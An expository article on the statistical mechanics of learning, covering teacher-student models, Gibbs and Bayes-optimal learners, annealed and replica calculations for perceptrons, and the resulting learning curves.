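# Bayes-optimal and Gibbs learning in high dimensions: how statistical mechanics computes generalisation from finite data

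## The setting: a teacher, a student and a finite set of examples

The statistical mechanics of learning is a field between physics and statistics that calculates how well a model predicts new data after training on a limited number of examples. The measure is the generalisation error, the trained model's expected error on a new example from the same source as the training data. The methods come from the physics of disordered materials, where a few averaged quantities, such as the magnetisation, describe a very large number of interacting atoms. In learning, the model's adjustable parameters correspond to the atoms, and the randomness of the training examples corresponds to the disorder. Much of the theory concerns two idealised learners. A Gibbs learner picks one model at random from those that are still plausible given the data, while a Bayes-optimal learner combines all of them, weighted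 by plausibility.

### The generalisation puzzle

Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how hard this is to explain. They trained standard image classifiers on true labels and, separately, on random ones. On CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a reduced version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. With no regularisation (no penalty or other device against overfitting), it classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about the rate of guessing, after training on random ones. A larger network also fitted 95.20% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

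The architecture and the optimiser were the same for true and random labels, so any guarantee that depends only on these must cover both cases. The classical guarantees are of this kind. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. If this dimension is small compared with the number of examples n, then with high probability every classifier in the class has nearly the same error on the training set as on new data.

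A class that can fit any labelling of its n training inputs has a VC dimension of at least n, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on its generalisation error. Researchers had encountered this problem long before 2016. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues cited experiments in which networks learned to read handwritten digits from considerably fewer examples than they had weights.

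Label noise makes the difficulty worse, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If a random 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, no classifier can disagree with fewer than 10% of new labels. An interpolator, a model that fits every training example, has zero training error. The gap between its training error and its error on new data is therefore at least 10% however large the data set, so no valid upper bound on that gap can shrink to zero.

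This is consistent with the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the classical guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, so a class too rich for such a guarantee may still do well on some sources. In statistical mechanics, one fixes the source and calculates the error itself, whereas the classical theory gives an upper bound. The answer therefore depends on assumptions about the source.

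### Teacher, student and posterior

Researchers usually specify the source of the data with the teacher-student set-up, which *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) describes in general form. The teacher is a fixed, hidden model whose parameters w* are drawn at random from a probability distribution called the prior. Each of the n inputs x has d components, and the teacher assigns it a label y with probability P(y | w*, x). This is the likelihood, and it includes any noise in the labels. The student is a model trained on the resulting pairs without access to w*. A simple example of such a model is the sign perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights w that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the inner product w·x.

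Bayes' rule turns the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, a distribution over the students that the data leave plausible. The Gibbs posterior is a more general version, in which any training loss may replace the likelihood:

P(w | data) = P(w) × exp(−β × total training loss) / Z

Here P(w) is the prior and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the inverse temperature, and it sets how strongly the distribution favours a low training loss. At β = 0 the data have no influence. As β → ∞, only the students with the lowest loss remain, in proportion to their prior probability. (Zdeborová and Krzakala multiply the logarithm of the prior by β as well, so in their version this limit leaves the single most probable student.)

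The ordinary Bayesian posterior is the case where the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1. With other losses, the correct β depends on the noise. Suppose the teacher is a sign perceptron, each label is flipped with probability p, and the loss is the number of training errors. Each additional error then multiplies a student's likelihood by p/(1 − p), so the correct inverse temperature is β = ln((1 − p)/p), or about 2.2 for p = 0.1. A student is matched if its prior, likelihood and temperature all agree with the process that generated the data, and mismatched otherwise.

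The temperature comes from an assumption about training. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) treated training as a random process that ends in a Gibbs distribution over networks, with more noise meaning a higher temperature. This is an idealisation, and ordinary gradient descent need not sample from such a distribution.

An obvious objection to the teacher is that real data, such as photographs, are not generated by a random network. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) concede that the set-up may look artificial, but argue that a theory of learning from a network teacher should have wider relevance because networks can approximate very general functions. That seems a fair reason to study the model, but it doesn't guarantee that an error rate calculated for random teachers will hold for photographs.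 Zdeborová and Krzakala claim less, presenting the set-up as a simplified, solvable version of the general problem.

### Three learners

The same posterior can be used to predict in different ways. The Gibbs learner draws one student from it at random and uses that student's output. The Bayes-optimal learner uses the true prior and noise distribution, and predicts with the posterior average or, for class labels, the majority vote. For a network with hidden layers, the average is taken over the students' outputs, not their weights. Most machine learning in practice instead computes a single optimised estimate, such as the student with the lowest regularised loss or the perceptron that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

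An example shows why voting helps. Suppose the labels are noiseless and students with 70% of the posterior weight answer +1 on some new input. In the matched case the teacher is statistically the same as one more draw from the posterior (the source of the Nishimori identities), so the true label is +1 with probability 0.7. The vote gives +1 and is wrong with probability 0.3. The Gibbs learner is wrong whenever its draw disagrees with the teacher, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The same calculation for other percentages shows that the Gibbs learner never errs more than twice as often as the vote.

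When examples far outnumber parameters, the posterior has a narrow peak, so the choice of learner hardly matters. When the two numbers are comparable, Zdeborová and Krzakala expect the most probable student to overfit badly, and they prefer estimates that average over the posterior. However, finding the most probable student by optimisation is usually much easier than averaging, because it avoids a sum over an enormous space of students.

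### Averages that describe a single data set

The theory averages the error over the teacher, the training set and the new input, and also over the posterior draw for a Gibbs learner. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts this average-case approach with statistical learning theory, whose worst-case bounds must cover many pathological situations. A practitioner has only one training set, so the average would be of little use if the error varied much from one set to another.

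In large systems, quantities that depend on a random data set often vary little from one data set to another. A quantity is self-averaging if, as the system grows, the probability that its value for one data set differs from its mean by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. Zhong (2023), in *Non-equilibrium physics*, gives an intuitive argument from the physics of magnets. A very large sample can be divided into many large pieces, each with its own disorder. If the pieces interact only weakly, a quantity that adds up over them is effectively an average over many independent samples, and its value per atom fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√N for N atoms. For N = 10,000 that is about 0.01. The argument carries over to learning only loosely, because every example involves all the weights of a perceptron, so there are no weakly interacting pieces. Zdeborová and Krzakala note that physicists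 commonly assume self-averaging and that proving it can be hard.

The theory therefore takes both the number of examples n and the input dimension d to infinity with the ratio α = n/d fixed, so that one can calculate the error at half as many examples as input dimensions, or at ten times as many. Classical statistics instead keeps the number of parameters fixed and lets n increase, which excludes the case where data are scarce. If d grew with n fixed, the student would learn nothing. Seung and colleagues found that the number of examples should generally grow in proportion to the number of adjustable weights if the error is to fall by a finite amount. A perceptron has d weights, so the ratio to fix is n/d. A network whose hidden width k grows in proportion to d has about kd weights, and for such networks Barbier and colleagues hold n/d² fixed.

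In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, Martin and Mahoney (2017) use α and β to interpret the random-label experiment. They treat label noise as a reduction in the effective α, and early stopping as an increase in temperature. In many solvable models the error changes abruptly at certain values of these parameters, a jump that a smooth worst-case bound does not capture. Their account is qualitative and does not predict the error rate of any actual network, but it connects the puzzle to quantities that a theory can calculate.

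### Free entropy and overlaps

The calculation starts from the constant Z in the Gibbs posterior. For a noiseless sign perceptron at β → ∞, with the number of training errors as the loss, Z has a simple meaning: it is the fraction of students, weighted by the prior, that fit every example. Before any data Z is 1, and under a symmetric prior the first example halves it. Since further examples keep multiplying Z by factors below one, it becomes exponentially small in d, and its logarithm is the natural quantity to follow. The free entropy is this logarithm per dimension, averaged over data sets:

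f = (1/d) × E[ln Z]

Some authors divide ln Z by n instead. For a matched student with noiseless labels, the average of −ln Z is the information, in nats, that the labels carry about the teacher. At finite β, the derivative of ln Z with respect to β is minus the posterior average of the total training loss, so differentiating the free entropy also gives the training error.

Taking the logarithm before averaging matters because rare data sets can dominate the average of Z. Suppose d = 100, and 99 out of every 100 data sets have Z = e^(−70) while the other has Z = e^(−20). The average of ln Z is −69.5, close to the value for nearly every data set. The average of Z is about e^(−24.6), and almost all of it comes from the exceptional data set. Zhong makes the same point for magnets, where ln Z is self-averaging but Z is not.

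Two further numbers describe where the surviving students lie. For students with a single weight vector they are

R = w·w* / (|w| |w*|) and q = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

where w, w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the posterior. R is the overlap between the teacher and a sampled student, and q is the overlap between two sampled students. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of order 1/√d, so R is zero in the limit for a student that has learned nothing. The overlap q measures how far the data have narrowed the choice. It is near zero when the plausible students point in unrelated directions, and it approaches 1 when they have closed in on a single direction. That direction may be the wrong one if the student is mismatched, in which case q is large and R is not. In the matched case the two overlaps are equal.

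R and q are order parameters, the counterparts of the magnetisation in a magnet. Physicists express the free entropy as a function of R and q, usually with the replica method (a technique for averaging a logarithm), and find the values that dominate when d is large. They then calculate the generalisation error from an overlap.

### From an angle to an error rate

For the sign perceptron, this takes only plane geometry. The teacher and student weight vectors span a plane, and the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = R. An input affects the two outputs only through its projection onto this plane, because any component perpendicular to the plane adds nothing to either inner product. If the inputs have no preferred direction, as with independent standard Gaussian components, the projection is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane.

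Within the plane, each perceptron divides the circle along a line through the centre, perpendicular to its weight vector. The two lines also meet at the angle θ. Teacher and student disagree exactly on the inputs that fall between the lines, in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. The wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, so the generalisation error is

ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π

A student with overlap R = 0 is at right angles to the teacher and misclassifies half of new inputs. At R = 0.5 the angle is 60° and the error is one third. At R = 0.9 the angle is about 26° and the error is 14.4%, which is still considerable for such a high overlap.

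Zhong derives the corresponding formula for a teacher that adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² before taking the sign. When inner products are scaled to unit variance, the student's error rate on the noisy labels is arccos(R/√(1 + σ²))/π. With σ = 0.5, even a student identical to the teacher mispredicts 14.8% of new labels.

The same geometry gives the error of the majority vote. When d is large, the students' values of w·x on a new input scatter symmetrically around the value given by the average of many posterior draws of w, so the majority vote matches the sign of that value. If every student's weight vector has length 1, the average vector has length √q and an inner product of R with the teacher's unit vector. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore R/√q, which equals √R for a matched student, where q = R.

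| Overlap R (matched, noiseless) | Error of one posterior draw | Error of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 10.2% |

As R approaches 1, the ratio of the two errors approaches √2. *Calculation of the learning curve of Bayes optimal classification algorithm* (1991) reports that the ratio also approaches √2 as α grows for a perceptron that learns from noisy examples.

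The evidence for these predictions varies in strength. A replica calculation gives explicit numbers, but Haussler and colleagues cautioned that it depends on an exchange of limits that nobody had rigorously justified. A theorem removes that doubt for the model and limit it covers. Analysing an efficient algorithm shows what it can achieve, though another algorithm might do better. Simulations test the formulas at finite size, and exactly solved models show how an effect arises in a simple case. Only measurements on trained networks can test whether the predictions hold for real data, where the teacher is unknown or does not exist.

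## Counting the students that fit the data

For a noiseless perceptron, Z is the fraction of students that fit every example, and the theory uses the average of its logarithm. Averaging Z itself is much easier and is enough to show why some learners improve gradually with more data and others suddenly. Physicists call this the annealed approximation, after materials whose disorder can rearrange along with the atoms instead of staying frozen.

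Group the students by their generalisation error ε. A student with error ε agrees with the teacher on a random example with probability 1 − ε, so it survives n independent examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. On average, then, each example removes a fraction ε of the group. Write the group's initial volume as exp(d s(ε)), where s is its entropy, the logarithm of its size per dimension. After n = αd examples the average surviving volume is

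exp(d [s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)])

The factor d turns small differences in the bracket into enormous differences in volume. When d is large, the group with the largest bracket contains almost all the survivors, so the Gibbs learner's student almost certainly comes from it. The entropy term is largest at an error near 50%, because most students are nearly at right angles to the teacher, while the second term is larger for groups whose students are more likely to fit the data.

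### Continuous weights: a gradual decline

If the weights can take any value, only the direction of the weight vector matters. The students at angle θ = πε to the teacher form a ring around it, like a circle of latitude around a pole. The ring has radius sin θ, and in d dimensions its volume grows roughly as (sin θ)^d, so s(ε) = ln sin(πε). Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives

π cot(πε) = α/(1 − ε)

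At α = 5 the solution is ε ≈ 0.155. A student with an error of 5% is far more likely to fit all the examples, but such students are so rare that, for d = 100, among the students that do fit, those with errors near 15.5% outnumber those near 5% by a factor of about 10²².

Both terms of the bracket are concave in ε, so the bracket has a single peak, which moves smoothly towards zero as α grows. For large α the bracket is close to ln(πε) − αε, so its peak is at ε ≈ 1/α. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found the same 1/α decay for networks whose training error varies smoothly with continuous weights.

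### Weights of ±1: a sudden drop

Now let every weight of teacher and student be +1 or −1. A student that differs from the teacher in j of its d weights has overlap R = 1 − 2j/d, and the number of such students is the binomial coefficient "d choose j". In terms of the error, the entropy is

s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2)), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This entropy measures the number of students rather than a volume, so it is zero at ε = 0, where the only student is identical to the teacher. Near ε = 0 it is approximately (π²/2) ε² ln(1/ε), which vanishes faster than the penalty for errors, approximately αε. At ε = 0.01, for example, the entropy is 0.0023 and the penalty is 0.010α. With one example per weight, there are already too few students that close to the teacher for any to be likely to fit all the examples.

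That leaves two candidates: the teacher itself, whose bracket is always zero, and a broad peak at a much larger error. More data lower the peak, and once its height falls below zero the teacher dominates. This happens when α exceeds the maximum over ε of

s(ε)/(−ln(1 − ε))

The maximum is about 1.448, at ε ≈ 0.255. The predicted error therefore jumps from about 25% to zero at α ≈ 1.448.

Haussler and colleagues credit the value 1.448 to Gardner and Derrida, who published it in 1989. A year later Sompolinsky and colleagues confirmed the jump with analytical and numerical studies. They also found that, for intermediate amounts of data, perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable state, where training can remain stuck although a better state exists. Baum and Lyuu (1991) gave a rigorous proof for inputs of ±1 in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, which required 2.0821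 examples per weight. The exact transition is at α ≈ 1.249, below both 1.448 and 2.0821.

The error can also jump when a perceptron's weights are continuous. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2026), in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*, studied such a perceptron whose output alternates between +1 and −1 as w·x increases. If the output alternates rapidly, a student only moderately aligned with the teacher gets out of step with it and errs almost half the time, so a moderate overlap barely improves the fit. Above a critical frequency of about 1.944, in their units, the replica calculation gives a discontinuous drop in the error. At frequency 3, the error falls from almost exactly 50% to 19% at α ≈ 3.21.

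Martin and Mahoney conjecture that "every" deep network behaves this way, because it has very few configurations with a loss just above the minimum. Their evidence is mainly an analogy with models of spin glasses (magnets with disordered interactions), which is weak support for such a general claim. At least one network, the continuous perceptron, does not jump.

### What the average gets wrong

Rare data sets can dominate the average of Z, particularly when the students resemble one another. If a million students each have an error of 5%, each fits 100 examples with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so on average about 5,900 fit. But if they all make their mistakes on the same inputs, all million fit about 0.6% of data sets and none fits the rest.

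The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the average is at least the average of the logarithm. The annealed entropy is therefore an upper bound on the true entropy, as *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) notes for perceptrons with ±1 weights.

For the continuous perceptron, Benatti and colleagues give the large-α error of the Gibbs learner as 0.625/α. The annealed value, 1/α, has the right form but is 60% too high. For ±1 weights, the annealed calculation puts the jump at α ≈ 1.448 instead of α ≈ 1.249. Between these values, only the teacher fits a typical data set, but a few exceptional data sets are fitted by so many other students that they dominate the average.

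### Rigorous bounds for finite classes

Haussler and colleagues used the same count to prove a bound. In a finite class, the number of surviving students with an error above ε is a whole number, so it is at least one whenever any such student survives. The probability that any survives is therefore at most the average number that survive. If that average is 0.01, then with probability at least 99% every student that fits the data has an error of at most ε. The bound holds even when students are correlated, though correlations can make it loose.

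In the limit of large d, the bound on the error is the largest ε at which s(ε) is at least −α ln(1 − ε), provided that the number of distinct error levels does not grow exponentially with d. The bound applies to any algorithm that returns an interpolator, even one that picks the interpolator with the largest error. The annealed approximation only estimates the error of a typical interpolator.

The simplest classical bound for a finite class treats every student with an error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. It uses the total number of students, 2^d for ±1 weights, and ignores how their errors are distributed. The table compares the predictions, all in the limit of large d.

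| α | Continuous weights, annealed estimate | ±1 weights, annealed estimate | ±1 weights, bound using error levels | ±1 weights, bound using total number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 32% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Like the bound in the last column, the VC bound decreases as d/n, up to logarithmic factors. To guarantee that a student has found the teacher exactly, such a bound has to fall below the smallest non-zero error, which is the error of a student with one wrong weight. This error is about 0.64/√d, so the required number of examples grows as d^(3/2) instead of d. For d = 10,000, the bound using the total number of students requires about 1.1 million examples, while the bound using error levels requires about 14,500.

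The gap can be even wider. Haussler and colleagues considered rules that output 1 when every variable in a chosen subset of d binary variables is 1. Suppose the true rule uses the empty subset, so it always outputs 1. Each random example rules out the variables that are 0 in it, about half of those remaining, so roughly log₂ d examples are enough to find the rule. For a million variables, that is about 20 examples, while a VC bound requires on the order of a million. If the true rule always outputs 0 instead, their error bound declines only gradually, whereas a VC bound is the same for both rules.

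A sudden drop in an upper bound does not prove that the error itself drops suddenly. Haussler and colleagues partly answered this objection. For a broad range of entropy curves, they constructed a class of functions in which some interpolator has an error nearly as large as the bound. One therefore cannot improve the bound much without further information about the problem.

The price of the sharper bounds is that one has to know the distribution of the inputs in order to calculate s(ε). For this reason the authors called their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The argument also fails for continuous weights, where the sum over students is infinite, although one can replace the infinite class with a finite set of representative students. (Bounds that use the prior probability of good students instead of a count can cover large networks too.)

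### The high-temperature limit

So far only perfect students have survived. At a finite inverse temperature β, a wrong answer multiplies a student's Gibbs weight by e^(−β) instead of eliminating it. The average factor per example is then 1 − ε(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to 1 − βε when β is small. If β goes to zero while α grows so that αβ stays fixed, the bracket becomes

s(ε) − αβε

In the high-temperature limit, the annealed approximation introduces no error. Each example has little influence, but there are so many that every student's training error is close to its generalisation error, and differences between data sets average out. The amount of data and the temperature matter only through the product αβ, so raising the temperature requires proportionally more examples to reach the same generalisation error.

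*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes a jump to perfect generalisation for ±1 weights at αβ ≈ 1.69, where the error drops from about 30% to zero. The peak at the larger error survives as a metastable state until αβ ≈ 2.08, so a student may keep predicting badly between these two values even though perfect generalisation is already the equilibrium state.

Researchers still use the limit as a check on harder calculations. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, applied the replica method to a network with many hidden units. They calculated when the student's units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, and found the threshold

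n/(dk) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

At high temperature the first term dominates, which agrees with the annealed result. As β → ∞ the first term vanishes, so on its own it would imply that the units align after almost no data. The full formula instead gives a threshold of about 0.57.

*SETOL* (2025) applies both approximations to individual layers of trained deep networks to estimate a model's quality from its weights, without test data. It treats the trained weights as the teacher and fits some of the theory's parameters to measurements. Under these approximations the average training and generalisation errors are equal, so the estimate leaves out overfitting, which a theory of interpolators has to explain.

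In 1992, Seung and colleagues compared both approximations with replica calculations for several single-layer perceptrons. They judged the approximations very good when the student could represent the teacher's rule exactly. Simulations of perceptrons with discrete weights in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung and colleagues, 1991) support a slightly weaker conclusion, because the annealed theory was quantitatively accurate at high temperatures but only qualitatively correct at low ones.

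### Rules the student cannot represent

*Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a model in which the student receives only some of the teacher's inputs, and the missing ones act like noise. If the inputs the student receives account for half of the teacher's squared weight, the best possible student has an overlap of √½ with the teacher and misclassifies 25% of new inputs.

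With enough data, no such student fits every example. At β → ∞, however, the annealed average counts only students with no training errors. With that much data, these students exist only for improbable data sets that contain none of the examples the student must get wrong, so the calculation describes learning from those data sets. Seung and colleagues found that both approximations generally give the wrong shape for the learning curve for these rules. They also found that the generalisation error can rise as the temperature falls, so fitting the training set more closely can make predictions worse.

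Haussler and colleagues extended their bounds to this case by changing the condition for survival. A student now survives if no other student makes fewer training errors. It must therefore make no more training errors than the best student in the class, whose generalisation error is ε_min. If ε_min > 0, a slightly worse student can match the best one on the training set by chance. Their general bound on the probability of survival then contains a penalty term that grows only as (ε − ε_min)²/(4ε_min) when ε is close to ε_min, instead of in proportion to ε.

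This weaker penalty can remove the jump. In one example, the teacher's weights are all +1, but at least a fixed fraction of the student's weights must be −1. The bound on the error still drops suddenly if ε_min is below 1.224%, but it declines continuously for any larger ε_min.

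## The replica calculation for a single-layer network

The free entropy averages ln Z instead of Z, so that a few exceptional data sets cannot dominate the result. This average is harder to compute than the annealed one, because Z is a sum over all students, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into terms that one can average separately. The replica method avoids this difficulty by averaging powers of Z. It comes from the theory of spin glasses, and Elizabeth Gardner applied it to perceptrons in the late 1980s.

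In *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, Lucibello and Malatesta (2025) carry out the calculation for a sign perceptron with ±1 weights and noiseless labels. The calculation is shortest in the matched case, where one can treat the teacher as another student.

### The calculation in six steps

Step 1: replace the logarithm with a power. For any positive Z,

E[ln Z] = limit as s → 0 of (1/s) ln E[Z^s]

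Here s is an exponent, not the entropy s(ε). The identity holds because Z^s = exp(s ln Z) is approximately 1 + s ln Z when s is small. Suppose again that 99 out of 100 data sets have Z = e^(−70) and the other has Z = e^(−20), so that the average of ln Z is −69.5. The right-hand side is −24.6 at s = 1, which is the annealed answer. It is −60.9 at s = 0.1 and −69.35 at s = 0.01, because a smaller power reduces the exceptional data set's influence on the average.

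The second step is to interpret the power s as a number of copies. If s is a whole number, Z^s is the probability that s students, drawn independently from the prior, all fit the same data set. Physicists call these students replicas. The average over data sets includes an average over the teacher, which fits its own labels by definition. E[Z^s] is therefore the probability that s + 1 random weight vectors, the teacher and s students, give identical labels to all n inputs.

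The third step is to average over the inputs. For fixed weight vectors and an input x with independent standard Gaussian components, the s + 1 inner products w·x/√d are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps between the weight vectors. The probability that all the vectors agree on one input therefore depends only on these overlaps, and the probability that they agree on n independent inputs is its nth power. Averaging removes the individual inputs but couples the students, which were independent draws for a given data set. The averaged expression depends on the overlap between every pair. Lucibello and Malatesta point out that inputs of ±1 lead to the same expression when d is large, because only the mean and variance of the input components matter.

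The fourth step is to keep only the dominant overlaps. We group sets of s + 1 weight vectors by their overlaps, just as the annealed calculation grouped students by their error. The size of each group and its chance of fitting the data are both exponential in d, so for large d one group outweighs all the others. The saddle-point method keeps only that group. To count the weight vectors with a given overlap, we introduce a conjugate parameter q̂, which acts like a Lagrange multiplier enforcing a constraint. The d weights of each vector then separate into d identical problems, each about a single weight.

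Step 5: assume replica symmetry. There are s(s + 1)/2 pairs of weight vectors, each with its own overlap. The replica-symmetric assumption is that all these overlaps have the same value q, and all the multipliers the same value q̂. One can then write every inner product as √q V + √(1 − q) u, where V is a standard Gaussian variable common to all the vectors and u is an independent one for each vector. For a given V the outputs are independent, and each is +1 with probability Φ(V√(q/(1 − q))), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. All s + 1 vectors therefore agree on an input with probability

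2 E[Φ(V√(q/(1 − q)))^(s+1)]

For s = 1 this equals 1 − arccos(q)/π, the familiar factor 1 − ε of the annealed calculation. A shared Gaussian variable also decouples the weights. For large d, (1/d) ln E[Z^s] is then the extremum over q and q̂ of

ln(e^(−q̂(s+1)/2) E[cosh(√q̂ V)^(s+1)]) + α ln(2 E[Φ(V√(q/(1 − q)))^(s+1)]) − s(s + 1)q̂q/2

Step 6: let s go to zero. The expression makes sense for any positive s, although the derivation required a whole number of copies. All three terms vanish at s = 0, so dividing by s and taking the limit gives their slopes there. The free entropy is the extremum of

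ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − q̂q/2

with

ψ(q̂) = E[ln cosh(√q̂ V + q̂)] − q̂/2

Ψ(q) = 2 E[Φ(t) ln Φ(t)], where t = V√(q/(1 − q))

A sum over 2^d students and an average over all data sets have become two one-dimensional integrals and a search over two numbers.

### The unproved steps

For any whole number of copies, steps 1 to 3 are ordinary mathematics, and one can justify the saddle point in step 4. The argument has three gaps.

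The first gap is the continuation from whole numbers to small s. The values of a function at s = 1, 2, 3, ... do not determine its slope at zero. For example, adding sin(πs) changes none of these values but raises the slope at zero by π. The second gap is the order of the limits. The definition of the free entropy takes s to zero first and then lets d grow, whereas the calculation does the reverse. Martin and Mahoney attribute the method's reputation for lacking rigour to this interchange. The third gap is replica symmetry, which the calculation assumes without derivation.

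The symmetric assumption can give a wrong answer. Suppose the labels are random, with no teacher, and we ask how many a perceptron can fit. For continuous weights, Zhong derives a replica-symmetric answer of 2d, which agrees with a counting argument Cover published in 1965. For weights of ±1, the symmetric solution shrinks to a single student only at α = 4/π, about 1.27. Lucibello and Malatesta explain that this is impossible because d binary weights cannot store 1.27d random bits. The error is already visible beyond α ≈ 0.833, where the formula predicts that fewer than one student fits the labels. Krauth and Mézard took this point as the true capacity in 1989, and mathematicians proved the value only in 2024.

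But a random-label problem is not matched. In a matched problem, the teacher is statistically equivalent to another student, which rules out this kind of failure. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017), Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the final formula for a broad class of matched models without using replicas.

Replica symmetry also does not require the students that fit the examples to form one connected region. For continuous weights they do form one, because each example cuts the sphere of weight vectors in half and an intersection of half-spheres is convex. For ±1 weights, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, describe typical solutions as isolated points, far apart from one another. But there are exponentially many such points, so two independent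 draws almost never pick the same one, and nearly every pair of draws can still have the same overlap.

### The formula for matched generalised linear models

The same steps work for any generalised linear model, in which the label depends on the input only through z = w·x/√d, possibly with noise. Sign perceptrons belong to this class, and so do linear regression and logistic regression. Let the teacher's weights be independent draws from a prior P₀ with a mean square of 1, and let P(y | z) be the likelihood of a label. In the matched case the free entropy is

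f = extremum over q and q̂ of ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − q̂q/2

One minimises over q̂ for each q and then maximises over q between 0 and 1. Only the functions ψ and Ψ change from model to model, and each is the free entropy of an inference problem with one unknown.

For ψ the unknown is a single teacher weight w₀, drawn from P₀. The learner receives one noisy reading of it, Y = √q̂ w₀ + noise, where the noise is standard Gaussian. Then

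ψ(q̂) = E[ln ∫ P₀(w) exp(√q̂ wY − q̂w²/2) dw]

The integral is the normalising constant of the posterior for this weight, apart from a factor that does not depend on w. The whole training set therefore gives as much information about one weight as a single noisy measurement of it with signal-to-noise ratio q̂.

For Ψ the unknown is the part of z that the learner cannot yet predict on a new example. The learner knows √q V, and the rest is √(1 − q) u with u standard Gaussian. It then observes the label y. The corresponding free entropy is

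Ψ(q) = E[ln ∫ P(y | √q V + √(1 − q) u) g(u) du]

where g is the standard Gaussian density. Ψ is thus the average logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the label before observing it. For a noiseless sign perceptron it rises from −ln 2 at q = 0, where the learner can only guess, to 0 at q = 1, where every label is predictable.

The remaining term, −q̂q/2, ties the two problems together. Setting the derivatives with respect to q̂ and q to zero gives the fixed-point equations

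q = 2ψ′(q̂) and q̂ = 2αΨ′(q)

The equation for q gives the overlap that the learner can reach from a reading of quality q̂. With a standard Gaussian prior, q = q̂/(1 + q̂), so a reading with equally strong signal and noise gives an overlap of one half. The equation for q̂ gives the quality of the reading that n examples provide about one weight when the learner knows the other weights with overlap q. A label gives more information about one weight when the others are better known, so a higher q raises q̂, which in turn raises q. If the equations have several solutions, the one with the highest free entropy describes the posterior.

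At the extremum, small changes in q and q̂ do not affect f to first order, so the derivative of f with respect to α is Ψ(q). With noiseless labels, each new example therefore provides −Ψ(q) nats of information about the teacher, starting at ln 2 nats, or one bit.

The formula also gives the prediction error. For real-valued outputs, Barbier and colleagues show that the smallest possible mean squared error is the average variance of the output given √q V. The optimal prediction averages the students' outputs. Computing one output from their averaged weights generally does worse, although the two methods agree for sign outputs.

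### Learning curves for continuous weights

Take a noiseless sign perceptron and a standard Gaussian prior. The fixed-point equations become

q = q̂/(1 + q̂)

q̂ = α/(π√(1 − q²)) × E[1/Φ(V√(q/(1 + q)))]

These equations are easiest to solve backwards, by choosing q and calculating the amount of data, α, that produces it. For q = 0.5, the equation for q gives q̂ = 1. The expectation is then about 2.615 and π√(1 − q²) is about 2.721, so α = 2.721/2.615 ≈ 1.04. A perceptron with 1,000 weights therefore needs about 1,040 examples to reach an overlap of one half.

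In the matched case R = q, so the error formulas for the sign perceptron become arccos(q)/π for one posterior draw and arccos(√q)/π for the majority vote. The vote's error also follows from the one-variable problem for a new example. The vote is the sign of the known part √q V, the true label is the sign of √q V + √(1 − q) u, and these two Gaussian variables have correlation √q.

The table compares both learners with the annealed estimate and with Hebb's rule, which sums the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, derive the error of Hebb's rule without replicas. The part of the sum along the teacher's direction grows in proportion to α, while the perpendicular part is a random walk and grows only as √α. The resulting error is arctan(√(π/(2α)))/π.

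| α | Overlap q | Annealed estimate | Gibbs learner | Majority vote | Hebb's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.5 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| 3.99 | 0.9 | 18.2% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 17.8% |
| 13.8 | 0.99 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 10.4% |

The annealed estimate is close at small α but almost 50% too high at α = 13.8. This qualifies the judgement of Seung and colleagues that it is a very good approximation for rules the student can represent. The table also shows that fitting the training data perfectly does not always give better predictions. At α = 1.04 the Gibbs learner makes no training errors, but Hebb's rule predicts better despite making some. With more data, the Gibbs learner predicts better.

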